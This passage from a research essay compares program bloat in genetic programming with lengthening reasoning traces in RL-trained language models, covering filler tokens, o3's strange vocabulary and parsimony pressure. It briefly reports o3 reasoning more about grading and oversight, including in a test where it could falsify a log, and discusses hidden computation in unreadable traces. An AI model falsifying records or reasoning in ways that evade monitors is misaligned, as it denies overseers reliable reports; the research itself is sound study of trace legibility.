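R1-Zero's rising accuracy is weaker evidence, because almost anything that changes steadily during training will rise or fall alongside accuracy. For a more direct comparison, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three small models, mostly with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy was often highest at an intermediate length. The best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty solved 19.5% with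 more than 12,000.

Longer traces still helped when answers were put to a vote. The researchers sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. It was right more often as traces lengthened, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. Suppose one model gives the right answer four times in ten and the same wrong answer six times, while another gives the right answer four times and six different wrong ones. Both are 40% accurate, but a vote would succeed only for the second. At great length, the models' individual answers were more scattered, but the most common one was more often right. Whether the extra text counts as bloat therefore depends partly on whether the user takes one answer or a vote.

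A theory of why traces lengthen in training should also explain why they shrank in other runs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median response lengths of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B fell during training, possibly because shorter responses were more likely to finish within the token limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO reduced a model's responses to questions about sound to almost nothing. When the researchers removed the length penalty from the paper's own method, which also scores the reasoning, responses grew without limit and without a matching gain in correctness.

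### Testing the theories of bloat

Most theories of bloat depend on how genetic programming makes a child program. The removal-bias and crossover-bias theories both require an operation that replaces one branch of a program with another, which GRPO doesn't have. The theory of modification-point depth requires local changes that a descendant inherits. Late tokens in a trace are somewhat like deep nodes in a tree, because changing them often doesn't change the answer, but later traces don't inherit the changed text.

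Protection from crossover cannot apply literally either, although diluting a penalty has a similar effect. Adding inert nodes to a program lowers the chance that crossover will hit the effective ones, and adding tokens to a wrong answer lowers the penalty on each token. But inert code protects good programs from damage, whereas extra tokens weaken the correction of wrong answers and dilute the reward for correct ones. Dilution therefore predicts that padding will build up mainly in wrong answers, where Liu, Chen and colleagues and Samineni and colleagues found most of the growth.

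Extra text might also protect a trace from sampling errors, since a second calculation can correct a mistake in the first. If this were the main effect of length, repeated attempts at a problem should agree more as traces get longer. Nohara and colleagues found more disagreement among the longest traces, so any such protection was too weak to offset other sources of error.

One theory attributes bloat to there being more long programs than short ones, and the same is true of traces. Take a correct trace with five places where the model could insert one of ten stock remarks, such as "let me double-check". There are 161,051 versions of this trace, and only one has no remarks. A search that chose among them uniformly at random would almost always pick a longer version. But if the model inserts a remark at each place with a probability of only 10%, it will write the version with no remarks 59%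 of the time. How often it writes a longer version depends on the probability the policy gives to those versions, which their number alone does not determine. For the theory to apply, training would have to spread probability evenly over equally good traces, and nothing in GRPO's objective requires that.

Selection by correlation applies most directly, because it requires only variation in length and a link between length and reward. Suppose a model writes four responses of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and only the two longer ones are right. The longer responses each have an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones −1. If an update makes the right responses 1% more likely and the wrong ones 1% less likely, the average length rises from 500 tokens to 502. If the two shorter responses had been right instead, it would have fallen to 498. The same mechanism can therefore lengthen or shorten responses,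 depending on whether a problem rewards long work. Division by length then changes how strongly each response counts.

Soubki and colleagues calculated a small policy exactly, and in it a trait that no response had could not become more or less common. Pretrained models already produce pauses and checks, so this limit does not stop their traces from growing.

To predict growth in trace length, we need to know how length correlates with success among answers to the same question. Averages over a whole test can mislead. Fatemi and colleagues examined a small reasoning model that used an average of 3,518 tokens for right answers on MATH-500 and 11,519 for wrong ones. Part of that gap may exist because hard questions produce both longer responses and more mistakes. GRPO does not act on such differences between questions.

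In genetic programming, growth stops when selection ignores fitness. The nearest equivalent in GRPO is a problem on which all responses succeed or all fail, so every advantage is zero. Such problems are common. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem, only 46.9% of the problems in one common training set, and 27.1% in another, had both right and wrong answers. When all responses succeed or all fail, the penalty for moving away from the reference model still applies. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO on four problems that the model could not solve, its responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Under PPO, which still penalizes responses when all of them fail, such problems made responses grow.

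In both fields, rare failures among many successes can affect length. In Langdon's long runs, the few damaged programs were smaller than average, so removing them increased the average program size. If 15 of 16 responses are right, GRPO gives the single wrong one an advantage of −3.87. If that response is unusually long, perhaps because its reasoning went off course, the penalty should tend to shorten later traces. Selection against rare failures, which kept Langdon's trees growing, could therefore make traces shrink late in training.

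### Context limits as a size cap

Genetic programming and the training of reasoning models both usually limit the size of what they produce. A trace that reaches the limit usually ends before it gives an answer, so it earns no reward and selection works against it. According to Mu and colleagues, most overlong responses in earlier work were wrong or endlessly repetitive. That work therefore raised the limit in stages, from 8,192 tokens to 16,384 and then 24,576, so that early training would not spend time on them.

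A length limit can also change which responses count as successful. If a problem needs 10,000 tokens of work, a limit of 8,192 makes every full attempt fail, so only a lucky short guess can succeed. With a limit of 16,384, a full attempt can succeed too. A change in length after the limit rises may therefore come from the new limit and be weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

Under GRPO, responses that reach the token limit also receive the weakest correction per token. With an advantage of −1, each token is penalized by about 0.00012 at a limit of 8,192 tokens and 0.00004 at 24,576. In the *Concise Reasoning* experiment on unsolvable problems, a limit of 20,000 tokens also capped response length, but nothing favored stopping sooner because every response earned the same reward.

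## Meaningless or strange text that may still do work

Training can lengthen traces for reasons unrelated to the problem, but text that looks like padding isn't always useless. It may let the model do more computation, and a reader can't tell from the words alone whether it does.

### An evolved circuit with hidden connections

Evolved hardware raised a similar problem in the 1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's grid of cells, each of which can perform a simple logic function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It had no clock to time the signals, and its cells react in a few nanoseconds, while the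 periods it had to distinguish are about 100,000 times longer.

A genetic algorithm bred 50 configurations at a time, each a string of 1,800 bits. Thompson's equipment scored each one by loading it onto the chip and measuring the output voltage. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

Thompson then looked for the parts that mattered. He first traced every path that could lead to the output, much like the backward pass through a linear program, which left about half the cells and wires. He then fixed cells at constant values one after another, leaving each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and a few of those had no path to the output. Fixing one of them made the circuit perform much worse, although no neighbouring cell read its value. Thompson suspected that these cells acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling,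 neither of which appears in the circuit diagram.

Some cells had effects too small for the automatic test to detect. Holding any one of them constant seemed safe, but holding them all constant made the circuit noticeably worse. Tests that score a trace one step at a time could fail in the same way, because many steps that each fall below the threshold might matter together.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It had evolved at a chip temperature of about 31 °C and began to falter at 23.5 °C and 43 °C. When Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

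The strings had a fixed length, so the circuit could not bloat. Thompson notes that populations like his tend to evolve towards circuits that mutations seldom harm, which may be why so few cells mattered. Adding inert code makes a program tree less likely to be damaged, but a circuit on a fixed grid can reduce that risk only by relying on fewer cells.

Like the circuit diagram, a reasoning trace leaves out some of the ways one part affects another. A language model can carry information from any earlier token to any later one, even when the text doesn't connect them.

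### Why a meaningless token can help

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the computation for a token can use what the layer below produced for that token and all earlier ones. Adding a dot therefore adds another pass through the layers, in which the model can compute something about the question. The answer can then draw on the results of every pass, even though the dot has no meaning.

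Dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. Unlike a written intermediate result, a dot carries nothing from the top layer back to the bottom to start the next calculation. If each layer can do one step, a model with 60 layers could do 200 separate calculations at once with enough dots, but no number of dots would let it complete a chain of 200 dependent steps.

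The same distinction appears in complexity theory. A transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those a fixed-depth circuit can solve. A long enough written chain of thought can take it beyond that class, but dots can do so only if their number grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the question. Dots may still help with problems within the class, especially those that involve searching through many combinations.

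### The dot experiments of 2024

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this on a search problem called 3SUM. The model is given a list of digit strings and must decide whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three strings work because their first digits add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and their second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

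A list of 12 strings contains 220 sets of three but only 66 pairs. The model can use a dot to add up a pair in one layer and to check in the next layer whether any other string completes the set. With enough dots, it can check all the pairs at the same time.

The researchers trained a small four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. Half the examples had dots between the question and the answer, and the other half had the sums of the pairs written out. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the model was right 100% of the time with dots. Models trained to answer immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to chance, even though they made five times as many passes through their training data. On lists of six strings, models could learn the task without dots.

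The benefit depended on the training examples. Models trained only on examples with dots did no better than models without dots. When the training included written examples in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as human reasoning usually does, the models failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs. At the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also gained nothing from filler tokens on ordinary test questions. Pfau and colleagues expected language models to learn to use filler tokens only if their training text included enough reasoning that could run in parallel.

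Even when dots were essential, some were surplus. The researchers froze most of a trained model and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. With 60% of the dots, it was right 98% of the time. They had supplied about twice as many dots as there were pairs to check, so an efficient method would have needed only about half of them. Identical tokens in the same response can therefore differ in whether they contribute to the answer.

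### Filler in stronger models

Later models can benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. When the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.2% to 51.0%. Dots, placeholder Latin text and stating the problem five times worked about as well.

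The model's improvement doesn't seem to depend on the prompt telling it that the numbers would give it space to process the problem. Its accuracy was still 50.4% without that explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers distractors.

Filler does not help every model. GPT-4.1 barely improved on the same problems. On generated arithmetic, filler cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%. Filler's gains are also small compared with those from written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so extra room for computation explains only a small part of how a trace helps on these problems.

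*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains on tasks with a few clear intermediate results. On small systems of equations, filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2, another large open model, from 18% to 36%. Counting or alphabet sequences helped less when scrambled. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the extra tokens to work on a question it has already read.

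The researchers also looked at what the models computed while reading the filler. One task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The researchers used the logit lens, which translates a model's internal activity at each layer into the tokens it most resembles. The first number tended to show up at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

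To test whether the answer depended on this activity, the researchers replaced the stored activity at the filler tokens with activity from a different question. In a task with one fact, the other question's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the two-fact task, replacing the activity at only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of replacing it at every position. The other 41 positions had little effect on that number. For the second number, 16 positions had 85% of the effect, so different filler tokens carried different parts of the calculation.

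Most of these tests used models that had not been trained to reason at length. An exception was Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model tested with its normal reasoning turned off. When asked to write its own filler, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. This shows that a reasoning model can use meaningless text it has written itself, but it is unknown whether it does so within an ordinary trace.

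Text may also help by prompting a model to recall related information. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones without reducing its performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares traces to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory. On this view, the words don't need to form an argument, though related words may work better than unrelated ones.

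### The unusual words of o3

OpenAI's o3 used some ordinary English words in strange ways, including "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade". "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in general web text. o3 used these words more often on graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming, so they were not just a response to unusual scenarios.

Other words had a recognizable but broader meaning. The model used "Redwood", as in the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to refer to almost anything connected with safety or evaluation. OpenAI found that the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" across five alignment tests.

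The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" changed meaning while OpenAI was training o3 on capabilities, before any safety training. Over the same period, the model reasoned more about grading and oversight, and longer traces don't explain this. In a test where the model could falsify a log, such reasoning became more common while the traces stayed about the same length.

The odd vocabulary and the repetitive loops seem to come from different stages of training. The phrase "overshadow parted illusions" already appears in a passage from before safety training, quoted in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. One of the researchers had first blamed capability training for the loops as well, but changed his mind after seeing that versions of the model from before safety training had far less of the extreme repetition. OpenAI's safety training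 included supervised examples that shaped the traces directly, so these examples are a plausible cause of the loops. A comparison of one model at two stages can't show that such training generally makes traces harder to read.

It is unclear whether the odd words contribute to the model's reasoning. One person put several of them into a prompt and found that o3 ignored them, although it remarked on other out-of-place words. This might mean the words are padding with no meaning to the model. However, a second person got less clear results with similar prompts, and a word may affect the model differently in a prompt than in its own trace.

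Some uses make sense. In one trace, a developer's rule "overshadows" a user's instruction, which is close to the word's normal meaning. "Marinade" looks more like a fixed habit. Of its 114 appearances in a set of published traces, 100 were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", and all 100 came from one test.

The obvious experiment is to delete or replace these words and have o3 continue from there. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI doesn't give them access to o3's raw traces. They also can't use gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, because researchers studying o3's vocabulary did not find it in that model.

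Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from these traces why the model acted as it did. One of the researchers warns in the same discussion that the traces often fit many mutually exclusive explanations.

### A second look at DeepSeek R1

For a time, DeepSeek R1 seemed to show that unreadable reasoning was common outside OpenAI. DeepSeek trained R1 after R1-Zero, partly to make its traces easier to read, but an evaluation found that many of R1's traces were still gibberish. The evaluation sampled three responses to each of 100 graduate-level science questions and had GPT-4o score how hard each trace was to read.

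All of these responses came from Targon, one of the outside companies that host open models such as R1. A later re-run used the same code and questions but a different host, Novita.

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score (higher is harder to read) | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

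The remaining answers were partly correct. The difference was largest on the questions whose Targon traces were least readable, with average scores of 7 or more. On those questions, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

Most likely, something was wrong with Targon's copy of the model that made its traces less readable and its answers less accurate. Both hosts appear to have used the same numerical precision, so the exact fault is unknown. DeepSeek's own service would have been the best comparison, but it no longer offers R1. Novita's copy is probably closer to the original, because a fault is unlikely to have made R1 better at science.

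The original evaluation's author found the re-run convincing and agreed that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He said he should have checked how well the model performed on each host before using the results. He had also received feedback that the judge gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow.

He did not accept that the re-run showed the gibberish was useless, since text can help a model even if clearer text would help it more. In a separate test, he had generated 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found almost no overall link between legibility and accuracy. More readable traces did better on some questions and worse on others. The researcher who did the re-run replied that he had made a narrower claim, that the gibberish did not help the model compared with readable reasoning. He suspected it did not help compared with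 no reasoning either, but had not tested that.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports difficulties in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes the limits of using a language model as the judge. In one experiment, QwQ, another open reasoning model, was given complete traces of varying legibility and answered from them. It did better with the less legible traces, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length.

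### Shorthand in DeepSeek V3.2

DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand, which drops verbs and abbreviates names, looks more like compression. The model's training penalized length, so it may have learned to express the same content in fewer tokens.

The token counts do not support this, at least for the abbreviations. The passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words spelled out. Even the better abbreviations save no tokens, since "Ct" and "Bd" are one token each, and so are "Cat" and "Bird".

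The blog essay on the language of traces argues that V3.2 is imitating people's hurried notes. That would explain the abbreviations, because a shorter word saves a person effort. The mistyped Chinese supports the essay's argument. One phrase is meaningless because it uses 到 in place of 道. Both characters are pronounced *dào*, so a person typing by sound can easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so there is no reason for it to make this mistake unless it learned it from human text.

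This is good evidence about where the abbreviations come from, but it doesn't explain why V3.2 uses them so much. Training may have made the style of human notes more common because notes tend to be short. Leaving out "is" saves a token, for example, even if some other features of the style waste tokens. The abbreviations could then be hitchhikers that spread because they belong to a style that is shorter overall. Testing this would require comparing many whole traces with versions in full sentences, and a single passage of 92 tokens is not enough evidence.

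### The dispute over drift

Researchers disagree about what happens to a model's wording when the reward depends only on its answers.

Some people expect the wording of reasoning traces to drift, because an outcome reward gives a model no reason to keep using words in their normal sense, just as nobody has to use standard terms in private notes. The best-documented example is the changing meaning of "watchers" in o3, and another example is R1-Zero's mixture of languages. Meta has reported that when it trained a model for programming, gibberish usually became rarer at first because it earned less reward, but could increase later if some responses containing it succeeded. People who expect drift also give little weight to readable traces from other developers' models, because those developers may have trained the traces to be readable. Anthropic, for instance, has said that it used to reward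 traces directly.

This kind of drift loosely resembles what happens in Cartesian genetic programming, where changes to unconnected nodes build up because they don't affect fitness. Wording likewise doesn't affect the reward as long as the answer is right. But a word whose meaning has drifted may still help the model reach its answer, whereas an unconnected node does nothing until a mutation connects it.

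Others attribute o3's strange text to a poor starting point or a fault in its training. In their experience, the traces of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models are much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If a model's traces start out readable, training may put little pressure on them to change. GPT-5 shares some of o3's odd vocabulary, but it may have learned it from o3's traces, so it may not be an independent example.

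They also object that the theory of drift is hard to test. If a model's traces are unreadable, that supports the theory, and if they are readable, someone can always say the developer must have intervened. This is a fair criticism as long as developers keep their training methods secret. A developer could answer it by training several models from different readable starting points, without rewarding or penalizing the text of the traces, and checking whether word meanings shift in all of them.

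A third possibility, with the weakest evidence, is that strange wording is an efficient code. V3.2's abbreviations don't save tokens, and o3 made its trace longer by repeating a phrase fourteen times. A good technical essay also conveys far more information per word than a typical trace and is still readable, so a model under pressure to be brief could write much more densely without inventing a code.

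The evidence shows drift in at least one OpenAI model. It doesn't show that outcome rewards usually cause drift, or that o3's wording made it better at solving problems. The open models that outsiders can examine have produced nothing as strange, except in results that may reflect faulty hosting.

### Separating inert, inefficient and necessary text

A strange passage may do nothing, or it may help only by giving the model room to compute. It may also carry useful content that plain English would convey just as well, or its exact wording may matter. Deleting the passage would lower accuracy in each of the last three cases, so deletion can't tell them apart. Replacing it with dots, and then with a plain-language version, would help to distinguish them.

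| What the passage does | Accuracy if deleted | Accuracy if replaced by as many dots | Accuracy if replaced by plain wording of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gives room to compute | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Conveys content inefficiently | Falls | Falls | Unchanged or rises |
| Depends on its exact wording | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The replacement text has to have the same number of tokens as the passage it replaces, because otherwise a change in accuracy could come from the length and not the wording. The model should also rewrite everything after the altered passage, since the text it originally wrote there may contain the original passage's results.

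None of the evidence on o3, R1 or V3.2 comes from a full set of these tests. The comparison between hosts suggests that R1's gibberish was worse than readable reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the gibberish was useless or only inefficient. In one V3.2 passage, the shorthand used slightly more tokens than plain wording would have, but nobody checked whether the plain version would have led to the same answer.

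The tests can err in either direction. Whoever writes the plain version may correct a mistake or add a missing step, which would make plain wording look better than it is. Or a model used to its own strange wording may do worse with plain English simply because it is unfamiliar. To rule out the second error, researchers could train two copies of the model for the same length of time, one on its original traces and one on plain versions, and compare their accuracy on new problems. If the plain-language copy did as well with traces of the same length, the strange wording would not be necessary, even if the original model had come to rely on it.

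## Parsimony pressure in genetic programming

Testing whether a piece of code affects what a program does usually means changing the code and running the program again, which is too slow to do for every part of every program in a search. Most methods of controlling bloat therefore use program size, which a computer can measure almost instantly. They make smaller programs more likely to survive or breed, without checking which parts of the larger programs are useless.

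### Limits on depth and size

John Koza, who popularized genetic programming, limited the depth of his program trees, and 17 levels became the usual limit. If crossover produces a child that is too deep, the system discards it and copies a parent into the next generation instead. A tree with 17 levels can have up to 131,071 nodes if every function takes two inputs, so the limit stops runaway growth but leaves plenty of room for bloat.

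When the system replaces oversize children with copies of their parents, it copies parents close to the limit more often than others, because they are the most likely to have oversize children. The population then fills with programs just within the limit, as *GP Theory and its Applications*, a chapter of the field guide by Poli and colleagues, explains. A depth limit produces bushy trees in which most branches reach the bottom level, while a limit on the number of nodes produces long, stringy trees.

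To avoid this, the system can keep the oversize child but give it a fitness of zero, so that it never breeds. Or it can retry the crossover with new cutting points or new parents. Silva prefers the first option. If the crossover-bias theory is right, every retry is another chance to produce one of the tiny programs that lead to bloat.

A size limit that is too tight can rule out every solution. One rule of thumb is to estimate the size of the smallest solution and add 50% to 200%. The margin matters because the smallest solution may be hard to find. The polynomial x⁴ + x³ + x² + x can be written as (x² + 1)(x² + x), which fits in a tree of four levels. Silva reports that genetic programming usually finds a solution with seven levels and rarely one with four, five or six.

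Silva's own method starts with a low depth limit, as low as the depth of the deepest tree in the first generation. It accepts a deeper program only if it is better than any found so far, then raises the limit to that program's depth. The method has no settings to tune. It still replaces children that are too deep with copies of their parents, but even if programs quickly grow to the limit, they stay small because the limit is low.

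She also tried limiting the total number of nodes in the whole population. The system admitted programs one at a time until the nodes ran out, and towards the end only very small programs fit. In many runs, the population collapsed to a few programs, often a single small one. On easy problems the search had usually succeeded by then, but on hard ones the collapse came before it had found any solution and left it with almost no variety to work with.

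### A fixed price for every node

The most common form of parsimony pressure subtracts a penalty from each program's fitness:

adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size

The constant c is called the parsimony coefficient. Programs still bloat if it is too small, and the population converges on tiny, useless programs if it is too large.

The 6-multiplexer shows how this collapse can happen when a program's fitness is the number of test cases, out of 64, that it gets right. A program that ignores the two selecting inputs and always outputs the first of the other four has one node and gets 40 cases right. With an IF function, a four-node program can get 48 right, and a ten-node program can get all 64.

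| Program | Cases right | Adjusted fitness, c = 2 | Adjusted fitness, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 40 | 38 | 37 |
| 4 nodes | 48 | 40 | 36 |
| 10 nodes | 64 | 44 | 34 |

The perfect program ranks first with c = 2 but last with c = 3. Even c = 2 is risky, because evolved solutions are rarely that small. A perfect program with 20 nodes would have an adjusted fitness of 24 and rank below the single node.

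The right value of c depends on the problem, the available functions and the other settings of the run. It can also change during the run. A penalty that is harmless among good programs of similar size may eliminate the first useful programs while they are still competing with single-node programs.

### Setting the penalty from the covariance

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, calculate a new coefficient in each generation. They start from the equation for changes in average size, which says that under fitness-proportional selection the expected change is Cov(size, fitness) ÷ mean fitness. The derivation has three steps:

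1. Replace fitness with adjusted fitness. The expected change in size is now proportional to Cov(size, fitness − c × size).
2. Expand the covariance. The covariance of size with itself is its variance, so this equals Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size).
3. Set the result to zero, so that the average size should not change. This gives c = Cov(size, fitness) ÷ Var(size).

The four programs used earlier to illustrate the equation have a covariance of 10 between size and fitness. The mean of their squared sizes is 750 and the square of their mean size is 625, so the variance in size is 125 and c is 10 ÷ 125 = 0.08.

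| Size | Fitness | Adjusted fitness | Chance of being picked | Size × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 4.4 | 0.275 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 8 | 5.6 | 0.35 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.175 | 7.0 |

The last column adds up to 25, which is the current average size. Without the penalty, the expected growth was 1.67 nodes.

The value of c equals the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. The penalty therefore cancels any average advantage associated with size, but a large program can still win if it is fitter than expected for its size. If smaller programs tend to be fitter, c is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus for size.

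The same equation can make the average size follow a plan. To change it by Δ nodes, the coefficient is:

c = [Cov(size, fitness) − Δ × mean fitness] ÷ [Var(size) − Δ × mean size]

Reducing the four programs' average size from 25 to 24 requires a coefficient of (10 + 6) ÷ (125 + 25), or about 0.107. In 500-generation runs on the 6-multiplexer, Poli and colleagues held the average size at 150 nodes, made it grow by one node per generation, or made it swing between 100 and 200 nodes. The simpler formula, which aims for no change, let the average drift a little but prevented runaway growth.

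This derivation assumes fitness-proportional selection and symmetric crossover. Tournament selection uses only the ranking of the programs, so the same coefficient may not hold size steady. Someone also has to choose the target size, and the method enforces it even if it is too small for a good solution. The method controls how many nodes a typical program has but does not influence how many of them are inert.

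### Keeping size separate from fitness

Several methods avoid setting a penalty per node. Lexicographic parsimony pressure uses size only to break ties, so if two programs in a tournament have the same fitness, the smaller one wins. A fitter program always beats a less fit one, so this rule can't make a population give up good programs for tiny ones.

However, it has little effect when ties are rare. Silva counted the different fitness values in the last generation of ordinary runs, each with a population of 1,000. On a logic problem with 33 possible scores, the median run had only about 11 different values, so ties were common. On a curve-fitting problem, where the error can be any number, the median run had about 337. With fewer ties, bloated programs can keep winning through tiny differences in error.

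A double tournament selects each parent in two rounds. Groups of programs first compete on fitness, and the winners then compete on size. The second round usually includes some chance to make it more lenient, so that the smaller of two finalists wins, say, 70% of the time. Size therefore matters even when programs aren't tied on fitness, but only among those that have already beaten some rivals on fitness. The method works only with tournament selection, and its results may depend on how strongly each round selects.

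The Tarpeian method gives a fitness of zero to a random selection of the programs that are larger than average. In a large population made up equally of the four kinds of program above, doing this to about 31% of the programs with 30 or 40 nodes would hold the average size at 25 nodes. The system never runs the rejected programs, which saves time but leaves their quality unknown. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) notes that the method becomes too aggressive if it rejects a large share of the bigger programs.

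Another option is to treat small size as a second objective. One program dominates another if it is at least as good in both fitness and size and better in one of them. Among the four programs, the one with 40 nodes is dominated, since the 20-node program has the same fitness. The other three are acceptable compromises, and the user can choose at the end from a range of solutions, from small and rough to large and accurate. However, no larger program can dominate a single-node program, even a useless one, so very small programs can take up places in the population that better ones might have used.

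Operator equalisation controls the whole distribution of program sizes. The user decides how many programs of each size the population should contain, and the system accepts or rejects each new child according to its length. This directly prevents the build-up of tiny programs that, according to the crossover-bias theory, causes bloat. Later versions adjust the target distribution during the run and have been almost free of bloat in experiments. The method wastes computation on children that the system then rejects, and a fixed target can be wrong for the problem.

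Some researchers instead change how they produce new programs from existing ones. Size-fair crossover limits the size of the inserted branch based on the size of the branch it replaces, which counteracts the asymmetry behind removal bias. Hoist mutation replaces a branch with a smaller piece of itself, so the program always shrinks.

### Comparing the methods

In 2006 Sean Luke and Liviu Panait published a comparison of nine of these methods, each combined with a depth limit. They used four standard problems:

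- fitting the polynomial x⁴ + x³ + x² + x
- steering a simulated ant along a broken trail of food
- deciding whether an even number of five inputs are 1
- the 11-multiplexer, in which three inputs select one of eight others

They compared tree size and the fitness of the best program in each run, looking for methods that kept trees small without making the best program worse. Different methods did well on different problems, but the simple linear penalty did best overall across the four problems, which they had not expected.

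Silva later tested the linear penalty and the double tournament on the same four problems, with 30 runs of each, and the ranking changed. She capped the total number of tree nodes each run could process, so a method that kept programs small could run for more generations. The table gives the share of runs that found a perfect solution.

| Problem | Fixed depth limit | Silva's rising depth limit | Linear penalty | Double tournament |
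|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 40% | 47% | 57–67% | 57–67% |
| Ant | 10% | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Five-input parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11-multiplexer | 30% | 23% | 20% | 40% |

The double tournament did at least as well as the other methods in the table on every problem, and it tended to find solutions earlier. The linear penalty did well on the first two problems, but on the 11-multiplexer its best programs were significantly worse than those of the double tournament. Silva concludes that the linear penalty depends heavily on the choice of coefficient, which would explain why it did best in one comparison and not in the next.

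With only 30 runs, a difference of ten percentage points is three runs, so most of the gaps in the table are weak evidence. Neither the rising limit nor the double tournament significantly improved best fitness over the plain depth limit on any of the four problems. They reduced tree size more reliably than they improved fitness.

### When pressure is necessary and when it does harm

Experiments like these can't show whether a method failed because of its settings or because it could never have worked. For some very simple systems, researchers have proved which it is. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) reviews these results. The simplest algorithm it covers keeps one tree and makes one random change at a time, inserting, deleting or replacing a node. It replaces the old tree with the new one unless the new one is less fit. With lexicographic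 pressure, it also rejects a new tree that is equally fit but larger.

The problems are artificial. In one, called MAJORITY, each leaf of the tree is one of n variables or its negation. A variable scores a point if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. With lexicographic pressure, the expected time to a perfect solution grows in proportion to T + n log n, where T is the size of the starting tree. Without pressure, it grows no faster than T log T + n (log n)³, which is only slightly worse. Trees grow without pressure, but not enough to slow the search much, and nobody has proved that pressure speeds it up.

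Small changes to the scoring make the pressure harmful or essential. In one variant, a variable scores only if it outnumbers its negation by at least c, where c is a whole number, not the parsimony coefficient. If c is 3 and the variable isn't in the tree yet, adding the first copy earns nothing and makes the tree larger, so lexicographic pressure rejects it. The tree can reach the three copies it needs only if it started with at least two. So for any c above 1, the algorithm with pressure almost certainly fails on a large problem. Without pressure, it accepts useless copies, and their number rises and falls at random until some variable reaches the threshold. The expected time to a full solution is then polynomial in n, so it stays manageable as the problem grows.

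The opposite happens in a variant called 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY. A variable is expressed only if it makes up more than two thirds of the copies of itself and its negation, and each further copy then raises the score slightly. A variable with no negations scores 1.5 with one copy, 1.75 with two and 1.875 with three. The tree keeps growing because these extra copies improve the score. As it grows, any particular leaf becomes less likely to be deleted, while new copies of every variable and negation keep arriving at the same rate. A variable that has not reached two thirds therefore accumulates copies of both kinds, which makes the required ratio harder to reach by chance. Without parsimony pressure, the algorithm almost certainly leaves a fixed fraction of the variables unexpressed forever. Adding pressure removes the copies that don't improve the score, after which a single insertion is enough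 to express a variable.

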